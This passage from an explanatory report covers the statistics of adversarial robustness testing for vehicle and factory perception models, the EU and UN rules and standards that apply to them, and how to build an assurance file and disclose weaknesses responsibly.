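where k is the number of runs per session and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same session. Sixty clean runs over six days, with ten a day and a correlation of 0.5, count as about 11 independent runs. The upper limit is then 24% instead of 5%. If runs on the same day always gave the same result, the tester would have only six independent runs and a limit of 39%.

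The tester can't estimate ρ from a series with no successes, because all the results are the same. It is safer to vary whatever an attacker could vary, by designing several patterns separately, printing each more than once, and spreading the runs over different days and sites.

Pooling results from different conditions causes a similar problem. Sixty runs without a failure, divided equally among six combinations of light and weather, give an upper limit of 5% on the failure rate for that mixture, but 26% for each combination. An attacker can wait for the worst combination. If the claim covers night driving, the night runs must be enough to support it on their own.

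### Attacks that nobody has devised

These limits apply only to more runs of the kind already tested. A new attack method produces a different kind of run, so no number of earlier clean runs can set a limit on its success rate. For example, the redesigned stop-sign attacks described earlier succeeded in simulations where older ones had always failed.

Testers can still report how hard they looked for a new attack. For example, they might give a separate team 20 working days, full knowledge of the defences and permission to design new patterns. If the team finds nothing, the owner learns that an attack is not easy to find with that much effort. This is useful, but the owner can't express it as a percentage.

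### Rules for vehicles

The main security rule for vehicles is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, it has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

To have a vehicle type approved, a manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system. It must assess the vehicle type's risks, protect against them proportionately, and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of its security measures. The approval authority also tests a sample of those measures on a vehicle, focusing on the high risks, and must refuse approval if the manufacturer's testing was inadequate.

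The regulation therefore requires tests but does not specify the number of runs or a maximum success rate. Each authority chooses its own minimum performance levels and reports them to the other authorities through a secure database, so there may be a pass mark that the public cannot see.

The regulation's list of threats includes false satellite-positioning messages, interference with sensors, and using a magnet to falsify a gearbox sensor's readings. It doesn't mention altered road signs, but an assessor would have good grounds to ask about them, because the risk assessment has to cover any other relevant risk. A manufacturer might argue that a sticker on a sign isn't a cyber threat, since the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components. But the magnet is also a physical trick that needs no access to software, and it is on the list.

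Manufacturers widely use the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 to meet the regulation. It describes how to analyse threats and manage security over a vehicle's life, but developers choose the tests and limits.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera that misreads a faded sign. It calls for developers to set their own acceptance criteria. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so a company could assign natural glare to its safety team and light deliberately shone at a camera to its security team. Unless the teams share results, each may assume the other has tested the camera.

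ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), covers AI in safety-related vehicle systems. It addresses undesired vehicle behaviour, including behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs. According to the iTeh Standards catalogue (2024), it provides properties for building a convincing safety argument but no details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. The Serbian standards institute, ISS (2024), lists it as due for revision since February 2026.

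Driverless cars will also face newer rules. On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies the rules as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Manufacturers must show that a system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. UNECE expected to finish the guidance later in 2026.

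### Rules for factories

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. The regulation excludes motor vehicles covered by type-approval law. Nemko Digital's *EU Machinery Regulation* explains that, under the section on protection against corruption, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazardous situation.

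The regulation states what manufacturers must achieve but not how. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* points them to EN 50742, a standard on corruption of machinery, and to part 4-2 of IEC 62443. Nemko Digital describes EN 50742 as still in development.

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Its four security levels address increasingly serious threats, from accidental misuse to attacks by well-funded specialists. Part 4-2 lists the functions a component needs at each level, such as authenticating users and protecting the integrity of data. An assessor can check whether a camera controller has those functions, but a controller that has them all could still send an authentic image of a marked sheet to a model that wrongly accepts the sheet.

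The Machinery Regulation mainly covers hazards from the machine itself. If a false thickness reading could make rollers close on a worker, the regulation applies directly. If it only makes the sheets too thin, the factory has to consult its customers' contracts and the safety rules for the finished product.

### Which products Article 15 reaches

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare the accuracy of their systems and take measures against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article sets no maximum attack success rate.

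Article 15 of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A of its Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, but vehicle type-approval law is in Section B. For Section B products, lawmakers have to build the requirements into the product's own rules.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to Section B as well. The Commission must now add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The law also postponed the high-risk requirements to that date for AI in listed products, and to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Those uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so Article 15 may apply to a model that protects a drinking-water plant before any comparable requirement applies to a rolling mill.

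AI that a factory uses only for quality control unrelated to safety isn't a safety component. This exclusion clearly covers a model that looks for scratches on decorative caps. It may not cover a model that inspects brake parts, because the exclusion doesn't apply if a failure would endanger health and safety. Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the model is high-risk by this route only if it also meets the Act's conditions on the product and the product's third-party assessment.

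Where Article 15 does apply, there is no agreed measure of "appropriate" yet. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in the provisions and aims to inform future standards and benchmarks. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes a checklist question on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider could answer "yes" to that question whether the tests found an escape rate of 1% or 40%.

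| Rule or standard | Duty or purpose | Testing | Pass mark for a misled sensor or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Manage cyber risk | Required, but not specified in detail | None in the text; authorities set minimum levels |
| UN Regulation 185 | Show that automated driving is safe | Part of the safety case | General comparison with a human driver |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Guide security engineering | Chosen by the developer | None |
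| ISO 21448 | Reduce hazards from design limits | Chosen by the developer; excludes security threats | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Support a safety argument for AI | Chosen by the developer | None |
| IEC 62443-4-2 | Specify security functions | Checks of each function | None |
| Machinery Regulation | Keep machinery safe | Left largely to standards | None |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Make high-risk AI suitably robust | No fixed test | None |

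These EU rules on AI robustness set no duty or test for the scratch detector for decorative caps, so its owner has to set a limit based on what letting a scratched cap through would cost.

### The assurance file

An assurance file lets someone outside the test team check the decision. It starts with claims specific enough for a test to disprove. An example is that printed material covering up to 25% of a stop sign makes software version 8.2 miss the stop on fewer than 5% of approaches, in daylight, on a dry road, at up to 50 km/h. A claim such as "The car resists altered signs" is too vague.

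For each claim, the file contains the criterion and the date the team set it, every run (including invalid ones), the controls, the raw sensor data, and the calculation with its independence assumptions. It also lists every failure found, including those the team later fixed, because an attack that worked on version 8.1 is a good starting point for attacking version 8.2.

The remaining risk comes from untested conditions, attacks that still work, and barriers the team assumed rather than measured. For the example claim, these include night, rain and projected light. A named person with authority to delay the release should accept that risk in writing.

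Manufacturers should monitor vehicles in service for the local clusters described earlier and keep enough sensor data to investigate them. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to report their monitoring results at least once a year and confirm that their protections still work. A factory can adopt the same requirement, using defects that customers find and results from its reference parts.

The file should also state who tells whom about a new weakness. An outside tester should first send the manufacturer a private report with the software version, test conditions, run records and controls, and should hold back the working pattern until there is a fix. Many software researchers allow about 90 days before publishing, but a fault in a LiDAR's electronics may take longer to fix. If other cars or plants use the same component, its supplier needs to know too, so that the other owners get a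 warning.

Finally, the file lists the changes that require retesting. For a car, these include a retrained model, a different camera or lens, new image processing, a changed threshold and a wider range of permitted roads or weather. For an inspection line, they include new lamps, a new coating and a new supplier. A newly published attack also requires retesting, even if the system hasn't changed.

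Legal triggers are a poor substitute for this list. Manufacturers must notify the approval authority of changes that affect a vehicle's cybersecurity performance, and the authority may order more tests. But under the Machinery Regulation, a modification is "substantial" only if it affects safety in a way the manufacturer didn't plan and requires certain additional protective measures. Retraining an inspection model could make it start accepting cracked sheets without counting as a substantial modification.

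After a small update, the team can replay its recordings and repeat the attacks that came closest to working. If the update changed how the system detects signs or defects, the 59 clean runs apply only to the old version, so the team has to run the series again.
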